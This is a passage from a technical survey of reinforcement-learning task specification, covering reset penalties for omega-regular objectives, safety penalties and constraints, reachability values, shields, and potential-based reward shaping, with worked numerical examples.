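Kazemi and colleagues restrict the environments and properties so that an agent can learn in a single uninterrupted run. The environment must be communicating, which lets the agent correct early mistakes (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*). The property must be an absolute liveness property. If some trace satisfies a formula φ, then φ expresses such a property exactly when it is equivalent to F φ.

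The patrol robot's environment qualifies if a lift brings the robot back to room 1 after a fall. Its task does not, because G ¬stairs never forgives a fall. The closest task that qualifies is

F G ¬stairs ∧ G F one ∧ G F two,

which allows some falls but requires that they eventually stop.

The product may not be communicating even when the environment is. For (F G a) ∨ (F G ¬a), the monitor has to commit to one half of the formula and cannot switch to the other. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset action that returns the monitor to its initial state and leaves the robot where it is. The agent can then get from any product state to any other by walking to the environment's starting state, resetting the monitor and continuing from there. Finitely many resets don't prevent the agent from satisfying an absolute liveness property, because what happened before the last reset cannot violate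 it.

The rewards are

- 1 for each accepting transition,
- c, a negative number, for each reset,
- 0 for everything else.

If the penalty is too small, the agent can earn a higher average reward by failing again and again. Suppose the lift takes one step and c = −1. A robot that patrols via the hall enters room 2 once every four steps and earns an average of 0.25. A robot that patrols via the landing enters room 2 every other step, but about once in a hundred crossings it falls, rides the lift and resets the monitor. It earns an average of about 0.48 even though it keeps falling. The penalty has to be below about −25 before every policy that keeps failing earns less than patrolling via the hall.

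The general bound comes from a short calculation. Let p be the long-run frequency of resets under a policy that resets for ever, and q the frequency of accepting transitions. Let p_min be a lower bound on p over all such policies that take one fixed action in each product state. If c is below c\* = −1/p_min, then

average reward = p·c + q ≤ p·c + (1 − p) < −1 + (1 − p) = −p,

because p·c < −p/p_min ≤ −1. A policy that eventually stops resetting earns at least 0, so no policy that resets for ever can be optimal. In the example, policies that fall for ever can go about 300 steps between resets, so the bound is roughly −300, much stricter than necessary.

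The bound, like the thresholds for γ and ζ, depends on the unknown transition probabilities. If the robot fell only once in a million crossings, c would have to be below about −250,000 to make the hall the better choice.

### Why payment by frequency does no harm here

This design again rewards every success, which earlier made a fast but unreliable policy look better than a steady one. But in a communicating environment, the best satisfaction probability for an absolute liveness property is either 0 or 1. If the agent can succeed for ever anywhere in the product, it can get there with probability 1 from wherever it is. If a risky attempt fails, the agent loses time but can always go back and try again.

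Under an optimal policy, all parts of the product where the agent could settle have the same average reward. If one had a lower average than another, the agent could earn more by moving to the better one. If this shared average is positive, each part contains an accepting transition, and the penalty rules out endless resets, so every run meets the property with probability 1. If the average is 0, no policy can meet the property at all. The reward still favours frequent success, but this only affects the choice among policies that are certain to succeed.

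The guarantee covers only policies that take one fixed action in each product state. Kazemi and colleagues give a counterexample for F G a that uses a policy with unlimited memory. In the pendulum task, such a policy would keep the pendulum up for one step before it falls and the monitor resets, then for two steps, then for three, and so on. The falls never stop, but they become so rare that the average reward is the same as for a pendulum that stays up for ever. Similarly, a pendulum that falls once in a million steps can earn a nearly optimal average, above 0.999, and still be certain to violate F G up.

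The method also works in environments where the agent leaves some states for good under every policy and all the other states are reachable from one another, but only for fairness properties in Sistla's sense.

### Tests with and without resets

Kazemi and colleagues used Differential Q-learning, which replaces discounting with a running estimate r̄ of the average reward. After action a leads from state s to state s′ with reward r, the algorithm computes

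δ = r − r̄ + max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a),

then adds αδ to Q(s, a) and ηαδ to r̄, where α and η are small positive step sizes. Subtracting r̄ stops the estimates from growing without limit.

They compared the method with the random-end scheme of Hahn and colleagues and the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues. In the first test, no method could reset the environment. For each method and task, they drew 200 random combinations of settings and trained each for 10 million steps. On many tasks, no combination for the two older schemes produced a policy that ever met the property. On every task, some of the new method's combinations produced a policy that met it with probability 1, though many others could still fail.

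In the second test, the older schemes could reset the environment and the new method still could not. The ten tasks had between 4 and 2,592 environment states, and up to 15,426 product states. The researchers tuned all the methods by hand, checked with a model checker that the learned policies were optimal, and averaged the learning times over five runs. The new method was the fastest on three tasks, tied on one and the slowest on three. On a small frozen-lake grid it took 1.0 second, while the random-end scheme took 20.2 seconds and the two-discount scheme took 9.9. On the task "doublegrid" it took 16.4 seconds, while the random-end scheme took 3.5 and the two-discount scheme took 3.1.

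Eight of the ten tasks used a penalty of c = −1, and one, "adverse", used −150. The theorem never covers c = −1, because p_min is below 1 and c\* is therefore below −1. The policies learned with c = −1 were still optimal, so the bound is sufficient but not necessary.

### An ordinary reward among the correct policies

A designer may also want the agent to do well on another measure, such as energy use, without lowering its chance of meeting the property. This is a lexicographic objective. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this by first keeping only the policies that are best for the first objective, then the best of these for the second, and so on. Hahn and colleagues had earlier combined omega-regular properties with discounted rewards, and Kazemi and colleagues use an average reward for the second objective.

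An exact solution can need unlimited memory. Suppose a robot must visit a charger infinitely often but earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays at its workplace. If it works for k steps between visits and each visit takes two steps, its average reward is k/(k + 2), which is 0.99 for k = 198 and below 1 for any fixed k. A robot that keeps increasing k reaches a long-run average of 1 and still visits the charger infinitely often, but it must count ever higher to do so.

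Kazemi and colleagues add one bit to the memory of the reward machine. While the bit is 0, the agent earns the ordinary reward, and at each step the bit changes to 1 with a small probability β. The agent then earns less than the worst ordinary reward at each step until it makes an accepting transition, which changes the bit back to 0. The agent therefore earns the ordinary reward most of the time, but occasionally, at random, it has to make progress on the property. As before, it can reset the monitor, and it can also reset the bit, each at a large penalty.

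For every ε > 0, if β is small enough and the reset penalty is then large enough, the optimal policies with one fixed action per product state have the highest satisfaction probability, and their ordinary average reward is within ε of the best possible. Lowering β towards 0 while the learned policy runs removes the remaining loss of up to ε. Skalse and Abate had shown that, in general, no Markov reward can put one objective strictly before another. The construction avoids this limit because it compares finitely many policies and fits β and the penalty to the environment.

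The learned policies met the property with probability 1 in all seven small case studies, which had 2 to 28 environment states. In the first, a two-state environment, the ordinary average reward was 0.999 out of a possible 1. The optimum in the other six was 0. Five of them averaged within 0.005 of it, and one averaged −0.1.

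## Penalties, constraints and shields for safety

Kazemi and colleagues had to weaken "never on the stairs" to "eventually never again" for their reset scheme. When even one violation is unacceptable, designers usually handle safety separately from the rest of the task. They can penalise violations, end the episode when one occurs, limit how bad a run may get, or block actions that could cause a violation.

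### How large a penalty must be

Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a goal, with γ = 0.95. If it enters a forbidden area, it pays a penalty c and the run ends. A short route takes 10 steps, but at step 5 the robot slips into the forbidden area with probability p = 0.05. A long route takes 20 steps and is always safe. The returns are

short route: (1 − p) · γ¹⁰ − p · γ⁵ · c = 0.569 − 0.0387c

long route: γ²⁰ = 0.358

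The robot therefore takes the long route only if c is above about 5.4. If the chance of slipping is 0.5% instead of 5%, c has to be above about 61. For small p, the threshold is roughly proportional to 1/p. Rarer violations therefore need larger penalties, and they are also harder to learn from. At 0.5%, a robot that tries the short route 50 times has a 78% chance of never slipping, and until it slips, the penalty has no effect on what it learns.

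The threshold also depends on when the robot slips and whether it can continue afterwards. It rises to 6.7 if the robot slips at step 9, because discounting shrinks a later penalty, and to 6.2 if the robot slips at step 5 but can still carry on to the goal.

If every policy carries some risk, a larger penalty may not help. For the earlier robot on the landing, with γ = 0.99, the expected discounted penalty is 0.099c for moving to the safe room (a 10% risk) and 0.0098c for staying (a risk of 0.0001 per step). The robot therefore stays however large c is, even though staying makes an eventual fall certain. This is an instance of Alur and colleagues' theorem for safety.

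### When a finite penalty is enough

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which a penalty guarantees safety. It considers deterministic systems and defines a state as viable if some policy can avoid failure forever from there. A car heading for a cliff too fast to stop in time has not failed yet, but its state is no longer viable. The paper's main assumption is that once the system leaves the viable states, it fails within T steps, whatever the agent does.

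There is then a finite threshold c\* with two consequences for every larger penalty. Every optimal policy is safe from every viable state, and it earns the highest return of all safe policies. The reason is that an agent that leaves the viable states can delay the penalty by at most T steps, so it loses at least γᵀc. Raising c lowers the return of unsafe policies without limit and leaves the return of safe policies unchanged. In discrete time, a sufficient threshold is

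c\* = [ R · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + D/γ − V ] / γᵀ,

where

- R is the highest reward per step in a state that is not viable,
- D is the highest reward for a step that does not lead to a viable state, minus the lowest reward for a step that does,
- V is the lowest return, over all viable starting states, of the best safe policy.

The threshold includes a factor of 1/γᵀ, so it can grow exponentially with the time to failure. For γ = 0.95 and T = 100, this factor alone is about 169.

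Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 per second while falling off the near end, so without a penalty, falling may earn more than crossing. Suppose the shelf is 1 metre long, the robot moves at 0.2 metres per second and a reward received after t seconds is discounted by e⁻ᵗ. To make falling worse than crossing, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one second and 39 if it lasts three.

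The size of the penalty needed also depends on the other rewards. In a simulated satellite that must reach a target orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range, any positive penalty was enough when the only reward was for reaching the target. When the designers instead rewarded being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be at least 111. When they subtracted reward for high speed and for using the thruster, it had to be at least 136.

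The deterministic setting leaves out the 0.5% risks that made the penalty so large for the robot with two routes. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to systems with disturbances if the agent can avoid failure despite any disturbance, but they expect penalties to harm the optimum if it cannot. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which uses penalties to train language models to reason, considers a penalty that grows without limit. An optimal policy with a finite return then meets the constraint with probability 1, but if no policy can do so, every policy incurs the infinite penalty.

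A larger penalty can make exploration worse and the numerical problem harder to solve, even where it is harmless in theory. Massiani and colleagues say it is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a neural network represents the policy.

### Ending the episode

Many designers end the episode at the first violation. This cuts off all later rewards, so if those rewards would be negative, the agent gains by committing a violation.

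Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step, to encourage it to hurry. With γ = 0.95, the discounted penalties in a run that never ends add up to 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20. If a fall down the stairs brings a penalty of 10 and ends the run, a robot that sees no way to the goal does best to fall at once. Even when the robot can reach a goal n steps away, doing so brings a total penalty of 20 · (1 − 0.95ⁿ), which is 9.7 for 13 steps and 10.2 for 14, so a robot at the top of the stairs falls on purpose if the goal is 14 or more steps away. A penalty of more than 20 for falling removes this incentive, because the step penalties never add up to more than 20.

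When an agent earns a positive reward at each step, ending the episode punishes it even without an explicit penalty. A robot that earns 1 for each safe step loses up to 20 by falling. But if reaching the goal also ends the episode, the robot has a reason to avoid the goal.

Adding the same number b to every reward can change what an agent learns. If no run ever ends, this adds b/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. If runs can end, it changes the returns of long runs more than those of short ones. For instance, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 turns a robot that hurries to the nearest exit into one that avoids every exit.

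### Safe agents that stand still

Suppose the long route in the first example does not exist. The robot can take the short route, for a return of 0.569 − 0.0387c, or stand still and earn 0. If c is above 14.7, it stands still, so it never enters the forbidden area but never reaches the goal either. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that such a policy fails the specification "eventually reach the goal while always avoiding hazards" just as an unsafe one does. The robot's probability of satisfying this specification is 0, when it could have been 0.95.

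A penalty that suits one building can be wrong for another, as with the charging robot and the pit. The robot needed a penalty of 61 when the risk was 0.5% and it had a safe detour. Here, the same penalty would make it stand still.

An agent can also learn to stand still even when a safe route exists. Early in training it acts mostly at random and may collect many penalties before it first reaches the goal, so it learns that moving is bad. A penalty for every time step would make standing still less attractive, but it would also bring back the incentive to end the episode.

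### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and the violations apart. The agent maximises

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]  subject to  E[ k₀ + γk₁ + γ²k₂ + … ] ≤ d,

where the cost kₜ is 1 for a violation at step t and 0 otherwise, and d is a budget. The designer now states how much violation is tolerable and no longer has to decide how much reward a violation is worth.

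A common way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method. The agent maximises its return minus a penalty, which is λ times the cost. During training, the algorithm raises λ while the expected cost is over budget and lowers it otherwise. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Paternain and colleagues with proving that, under mild conditions, the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead restricts each policy update so that the cost stays close to the budget.

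The penalised and constrained problems can have the same optimal value but different optimal policies. In the example with two routes, the short route has an expected discounted cost of 0.0387 and the long route a cost of 0. For a budget of 0.01, the best policy takes the short route at random in about 26% of runs. But with a penalty, the agent always prefers the short route when λ is below 5.4 and the long route when λ is above it. At the threshold, every mixture of the two routes has the same penalised return, including mixtures that are far over budget. Massiani and colleagues show the same problem in a simpler system with two actions, where every policy from never failing to always failing is optimal at the correct penalty.

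A budget also means something different from "never":

- The policy that takes the short route in 26% of runs enters the forbidden area in 1.3% of all runs, and the constraint counts this as a success.
- Discounting makes late violations cheap. A policy that is certain to violate the property at step 90 has a cost of 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.0099, which is within the budget of 0.01.
- The constraint applies to an average over runs. If a run can contain several violations, a few disastrous runs can be within budget as long as the others are clean.

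When d = 0, the constraint does mean "never", with probability 1. Massiani and colleagues show that the problem then reduces to an ordinary one in which the agent may only move between viable states. But an agent that learns by trial and error does not know at the start which actions keep it in viable states, so it can still violate the constraint during training.

*Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) replaces the budget with a logical requirement. Its method finds the policy with the highest discounted return among those that satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1, so satisfying the formula takes strict priority over reward, as in a lexicographic objective. The method can handle liveness as well as safety, but it requires known transition probabilities and has no solution if every policy has some chance of violating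 the formula.

### The worst moment of a run

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, judges a run by its most dangerous moment. Let g(s) be the distance from state s to the nearest forbidden state, with negative values inside the forbidden area. The safety value of a state is

V(s) = max over policies of min over times t of g(sₜ), starting from s.

If V(s) is positive, the agent can keep a safe distance forever. Safe moments cannot offset a dangerous one, so a robot that spends a day 5 metres from the stairs and then falls has a negative value, even though the fall would barely change the sum of its distances.

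The value satisfies a version of the Bellman equation, V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }, where s′ is the state that action a leads to. This equation can have wrong solutions, like the undiscounted equations for recurring goals. For a robot that can only stand still 1 metre from the edge, it reads V = min{1, V}, and every number up to 1 solves it. As *λ-Reachability* (2026) recounts, Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 by adding a discount factor. Written so that higher values are safer, their equation is

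V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

For the robot at the edge, the only solution is now 1. In general the solution is unique, so standard learning algorithms can estimate it. It approaches the exact safety value as γ approaches 1.

For any fixed γ below 1, however, the discounted value can be positive even when failure is certain. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from the edge, will be over it after j steps whatever it does, and from then on has g = −1. The exact value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γʲ, which is positive if the fall is at least 14 steps away with γ = 0.95, or at least 69 steps away with γ = 0.99. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted formulations for changing the meaning of reachability in this way and proposes one that keeps the correct boundary between safe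 and unsafe states.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the robust form of the method, which treats random disturbances as an opponent that tries to cause a failure. A positive value then means that the agent can stay safe whatever the opponent does. A positive average over random outcomes does not guarantee this. If the closest approach is 2 metres in 90% of runs and −1 metre in the rest, the average is 1.7 metres, although one run in ten fails.

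Learning the values also weakens the guarantee. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that good estimates need many samples, which are hard to collect when every attempt has to be safe. The safety value doesn't measure progress on the task, so a robot scores best by staying as far from the stairs as possible. Engineers therefore often leave the task to another controller and use the safety value only to decide when a backup controller must take over.

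### How a shield blocks unsafe actions

A shield also separates safety from the task, but derives its rules from a temporal formula. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct one before training starts:

1. Translate the safety property into an automaton that enters an error state at the first violation.
2. Write down an abstraction of the environment, a coarse model of which labels can follow which actions. It needs no probabilities.
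3. Combine the two into a game. In each round, the environment picks any label that the abstraction allows, and then the agent picks an action.
4. Remove the error states from the game. Then remove every state in which the environment can pick a label that leaves the agent no action leading to a remaining state. Repeat until nothing changes. The remaining states are the winning region.
5. During training and use, allow only actions that lead to a state in the winning region.

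A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

For example, Alshiekh and colleagues consider a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield does not let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill it. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

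For the patrol robot, a shield removes the option of crossing the landing. With γ = 0.9, the discounted reward favoured the landing, but the shielded robot can earn its reward only by using the hall. The shield enforces the safety part of the task, so the reward only has to encourage the patrol.

If the abstraction covers everything the environment can do, no shielded run violates the property, even at the start of training. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction would then violate the property with nonzero probability, whatever the agent did next. Algorithms that converge in ordinary MDPs still converge with a shield if the agent can observe the shield's state.

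Someone has to supply the shield's abstraction of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because without any model one cannot know in advance which actions are unsafe. The shield also does not account for probabilities, so it treats a one-in-a-million risk the same as a one-in-two risk. If every route to the goal carries some risk, the shield blocks them all and the robot stands still.

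The shield also has to stay on after training. When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer can either punish the agent for choosing that action or credit the choice with the reward for the replacement. Punishment does not guarantee that the final policy avoids the unsafe action, and crediting the choice gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

In tests on a 9-by-9 grid, an agent with large penalties and no shield did not reach the highest reward, while a shielded agent did. In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed.

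### A shield that keeps liveness possible

An ordinary shield can prevent an agent from ever finishing its task, and its guarantee fails if the abstraction is wrong. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, address both problems. They use a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, in which every specification has the form

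assumptions about the environment → guarantees by the system.

Each side can contain starting conditions, rules for single steps and goals of the form G F a. Tools can compute a winning strategy for such a specification in polynomial time, whereas full LTL takes doubly exponential time. For these specifications, the winning region contains only states from which the system can still meet all its G F goals. A shield that keeps the agent in this region blocks any action that would make those goals impossible to meet. It does not make the agent pursue them, so the agent still needs a suitable reward.

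In the Minepump task, a controller has to pump water out of a mine without igniting methane. The guarantees are

G(highwater → X pump) and G(methane → X ¬pump),

and the designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees contradict each other and the original shield has no allowed action. The adaptive shield then goes through the following steps:

1. A checker detects that the environment has violated an assumption.
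2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened.
3. A second program tests whether the system can still meet its guarantees. If it cannot, the first program weakens the guarantees too.
4. The second program computes a new shield from the repaired specification.

For Minepump, the repair requires pumping only when there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues also add the liveness goal that high water always eventually clears. No controller can guarantee this if methane may stay forever, so they must assume that two methane-free steps in a row occur infinitely often. With GR(1), the designer must state such an assumption explicitly, because otherwise the test in step 3 fails.

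They trained agents under the original assumptions and then tested them in an environment where one of those assumptions no longer held. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, oxygen ran out twice as fast once it fell to a certain level. The repair kept the rule that oxygen never reaches zero and dropped the goals of reaching divers at depths that were no longer safe. The results in the changed environments follow, with success measured as the share of episodes that met the repaired guarantees.

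| Method | Minepump reward | Minepump success | Seaquest reward | Seaquest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | −672 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Fixed shield, original specification | −747 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Adaptive shield | −765 | 100% | 59 | 100% |
| CPO | −780 | 1% | 20 | 100% |
| Lagrangian method | −691 | 1% | 22 | 100% |

In Minepump, CPO and the Lagrangian method met the constraints throughout training, but what they learned did not carry over to the new situation. In Seaquest, they stayed safe by playing very cautiously. Even before the environment changed, they scored only about 20 points, compared with 225 for the agent with the adaptive shield.

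The 100% success rates need careful reading because the repair changes the standard the agent has to meet. A designer who considers flooding worse than methane would not accept the repaired Minepump specification. Because the specification is written in logic, a person can at least see which requirement the repair weakened.

### Penalties, constraints and safety filters compared

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, compared several approaches on two simulated tasks where safety and reward conflict. In one, a wheeled vehicle follows a winding path that leaves its lane. In the other, a quadrotor drone flies a vertical loop that rises above a height limit. Their method adds a safety layer that works much like a post-posed shield. It replaces each action with the closest one from which a backup policy can still bring the system to a small region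 proven safe. They trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy on 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian method | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
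| Safety layer | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty did better than both constrained methods on safety, but the vehicle followed its path only half as closely as with the safety layer. The safety layer had the important advantage of using an exact model of how the vehicle and the drone move. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from the trained drone, the share of safe episodes dropped to 0%. When they trained a drone without the layer and added it afterwards, every episode was safe, but tracking errors were 41–45% larger than when the drone had trained with it.

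A shield can also learn its dynamics model from data, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026). That shield prevented all violations in ten environments once its estimates were well calibrated, and in seven of them it had the highest average reward among the methods that were always safe. It still needs a backup controller and a known safe region, which CPO and the Lagrangian method don't need.

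A shield that only estimates the risk of each action reduces violations but does not rule them out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses between longer manoeuvres, such as driving to the next crossing. The shield learns the probability that a whole manoeuvre stays safe, multiplies the agent's probability of choosing that manoeuvre by it, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent is equally likely to choose either of two manoeuvres with safety probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it still picks the dangerous one 10% of the time after shielding.

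Ascari and colleagues tested this in a simulated city where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination. On a small map where the agent sometimes repeated its last move instead of making the one it chose, the shield caused 79% fewer violations than a penalty and 80% fewer than a Lagrangian method while it was learning the probabilities. When it had learned the probabilities beforehand, it caused 99% fewer violations than either method. On a large map where the safe route was a long detour, the shield caused 83% fewer violations than the Lagrangian method while learning the probabilities. An older shield that checks only the next step also had few violations on this map, but its agent never learned to reach the destination.

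## Rewarding partial progress

In Ascari and colleagues' simulated city, the agent earned a reward only when it reached its destination. Many of the faithful rewards described so far also give a positive value for success and 0 for everything else. An agent can't learn anything from such a reward until it succeeds by chance.

### Rewards that exploration never finds

Suppose a robot must choose the right one of two doors 20 times in a row to reach its charger, and any wrong door ends the run. A robot that chooses at random succeeds in about one in a million (2²⁰) runs. After 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that every return has been 0, so its estimates for all the doors are still equal. If each right door also earns a small reward, the robot picks the wrong door about once on average at each stage, keeps to the right one after that, and reaches the charger after about 20 runs.

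Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024) note in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* that an agent rewarded only for success may need hundreds of thousands of exploratory episodes. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes Laud and DeJong's measure of this difficulty, the "reward horizon", which is the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. When the horizon is short, learning time grows with the size of a critical region of the environment rather than the size of the whole environment. Hahn and colleagues' scheme, which rewards every accepting transition, shortens the wait for the first reward, but the agent still has to find an accepting transition without help.

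### A bonus that pays for going in circles

Reward shaping adds rewards for partial progress. Suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching its charger, which ends the run, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for entering a checkpoint on the way. The robot can step off the checkpoint and back on, and so collect the bonus at every second step. With γ = 0.99, this loop is worth

0.1 · (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 5.

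The charger is worth at most 1, so the robot circles forever. For the robot to leave the loop, the bonus has to be below about 0.018 if the charger is 10 steps from the checkpoint, and below about 0.007 if it is 100 steps away. Raising γ made the charging robot more careful about the pit, but it makes this problem worse, and at γ = 0.999 the loop is worth 50.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They added a reward for progress towards the goal, and the agent learned to ride in circles. Every circle includes some riding towards the goal, so the agent gains reward on each lap unless riding away brings an equal penalty.

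### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot cause this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, and adds to the reward for a step from s to s′ the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For discounted returns, the best policies with this bonus are exactly the best policies without it. The proof adds up the bonuses of a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

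[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is bounded, the first term vanishes as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The starting state does not depend on the policy, so the bonus shifts the return of every policy by the same amount.

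If the checkpoint has a potential of 0.1 and the neighbouring state has a potential of 0, the agent receives 0.99 · 0.1 = 0.099 for stepping on. Stepping off one step later gives −0.1, which is discounted to −0.099, so the two rewards cancel and the loop now gives no net reward.

The bonus for a single step can still look odd. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the charger. A robot that stands still 10 steps away earns a bonus of 0.99 · (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 if it stands there forever. But a robot that walks to the charger also collects a discounted total of 10 in bonuses, plus the reward for arriving.

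Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any bonus for transitions that does not have this form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the transitions or the rewards. Other bonuses may therefore be harmless in a particular building, but only a potential-based bonus is harmless in every building.

Shaping can make a reward easier to learn from, but it also preserves the reward's faults because it doesn't change how policies are ranked. For example, the optimal policy for the charging robot with γ = 0.99 still takes the shortcut past the pit, whatever potential is used.

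How much easier learning becomes depends on the potential. Bahrpeyma describes a result by Wiewiora for algorithms that store their estimates in a table. Adding the bonus has the same effect on learning as starting the estimate for every action in state s at Φ(s), provided the agent's choices depend only on the differences between estimates. The potential is thus a first guess at how good each state is. If the designer could set Φ(s) to the highest return available from s, the best actions would earn 0 on average and all others less, so the agent could recognise a mistake one step after making it. This equivalence is less exact with neural networks. Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential can improve learning in practice, although in theory it should make no difference.

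### Terminal states, time limits and average reward

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that if a run ends after T steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish. This term can depend on what the agent did, so *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a potential of 0 in every terminal state.

Time limits need the same care. Suppose every run stops after 50 steps and the start has a potential of 0. One policy reaches the charger at step 50, for a return of about 0.61. Another walks to a locked glass door beside the charger, where the potential is 2 because the charger is close. If it is there when time runs out, the potential has added 0.99⁵⁰ · 2 = 1.21 to its return, twice what the successful policy earns. The designer can prevent this by counting the potential as 0 at the last step, wherever the robot is, which cancels the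 reward the robot has gained from the potential.

For average reward, the bonus must be Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without γ. Over T steps, the bonuses add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and this sum divided by T approaches zero as T grows. If the designer leaves γ = 0.99 in the formula, a robot loses 0.1 per step by staying where the potential is 10 and nothing by staying where it is 0, so the bonus would steer it away from the places it should seek.

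*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result for average reward, in which the potential Φ(s, a) can also depend on the action. The method learns the value of each action minus its potential. Because the potential can differ between actions in the same state, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing them. An agent that skips this step may choose the wrong action even if it has learned these values perfectly.

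### Potentials from an automaton

A designer who has written the task as a formula already has a measure of progress, because the monitor's state records how much of the task remains. Kwon and colleagues use a distance to acceptance for tasks that a finite run can complete. An accepting state has distance 0. For any other monitor state q from which acceptance is possible,

d(q) = min over next states q′ of [ d(q′) + log₂(2ⁿ/m) ],

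where n is the number of labels and m is the number of label combinations that move the monitor from q to q′. A move that half of all combinations trigger adds 1, and one that a quarter trigger adds 2. A trap gets a distance larger than all the others.

In their example, a robot on a grid must collect an orange and a blue flag in either order without touching a yellow one. The distance is 2 at the start, 1 after one flag, 0 after both and 15 in the trap. Kwon and colleagues first try paying the robot for each reduction in distance. The robot cannot circle for this reward, because it pays only for moves that the monitor can never undo. It still goes wrong in another way. With episodes of 25 steps and γ = 0.9, they compare three policies:

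- "Blue only" collects the blue flag at step 10 and then has too little time to reach the orange one.
- "Both flags" collects the orange flag at step 16 and the blue one at step 20.
- "Yellow" walks straight into the yellow flag at step 5, which ends the episode.

The last column of the table gives the return under a different reward, which is 1 for completing the task plus a bonus based on the potential 2 − d(q). The potential is set to 0 when the episode ends.

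| Policy | Reward for progress | Progress reward and penalty for delay | Reward for success with a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue only | 0.39 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Both flags | 0.34 | −1.33 | 0.14 |
| Yellow | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |

The reward for progress favours the policy that never finishes, because an early first flag is worth more than two late ones. Adding a penalty for every step without progress makes failing immediately the best policy. With the potential, the first flag adds 0.9, each later step with one flag subtracts 0.1, and the end of the episode subtracts the rest of the bonus. Only the policy that completes the task then has a positive return.

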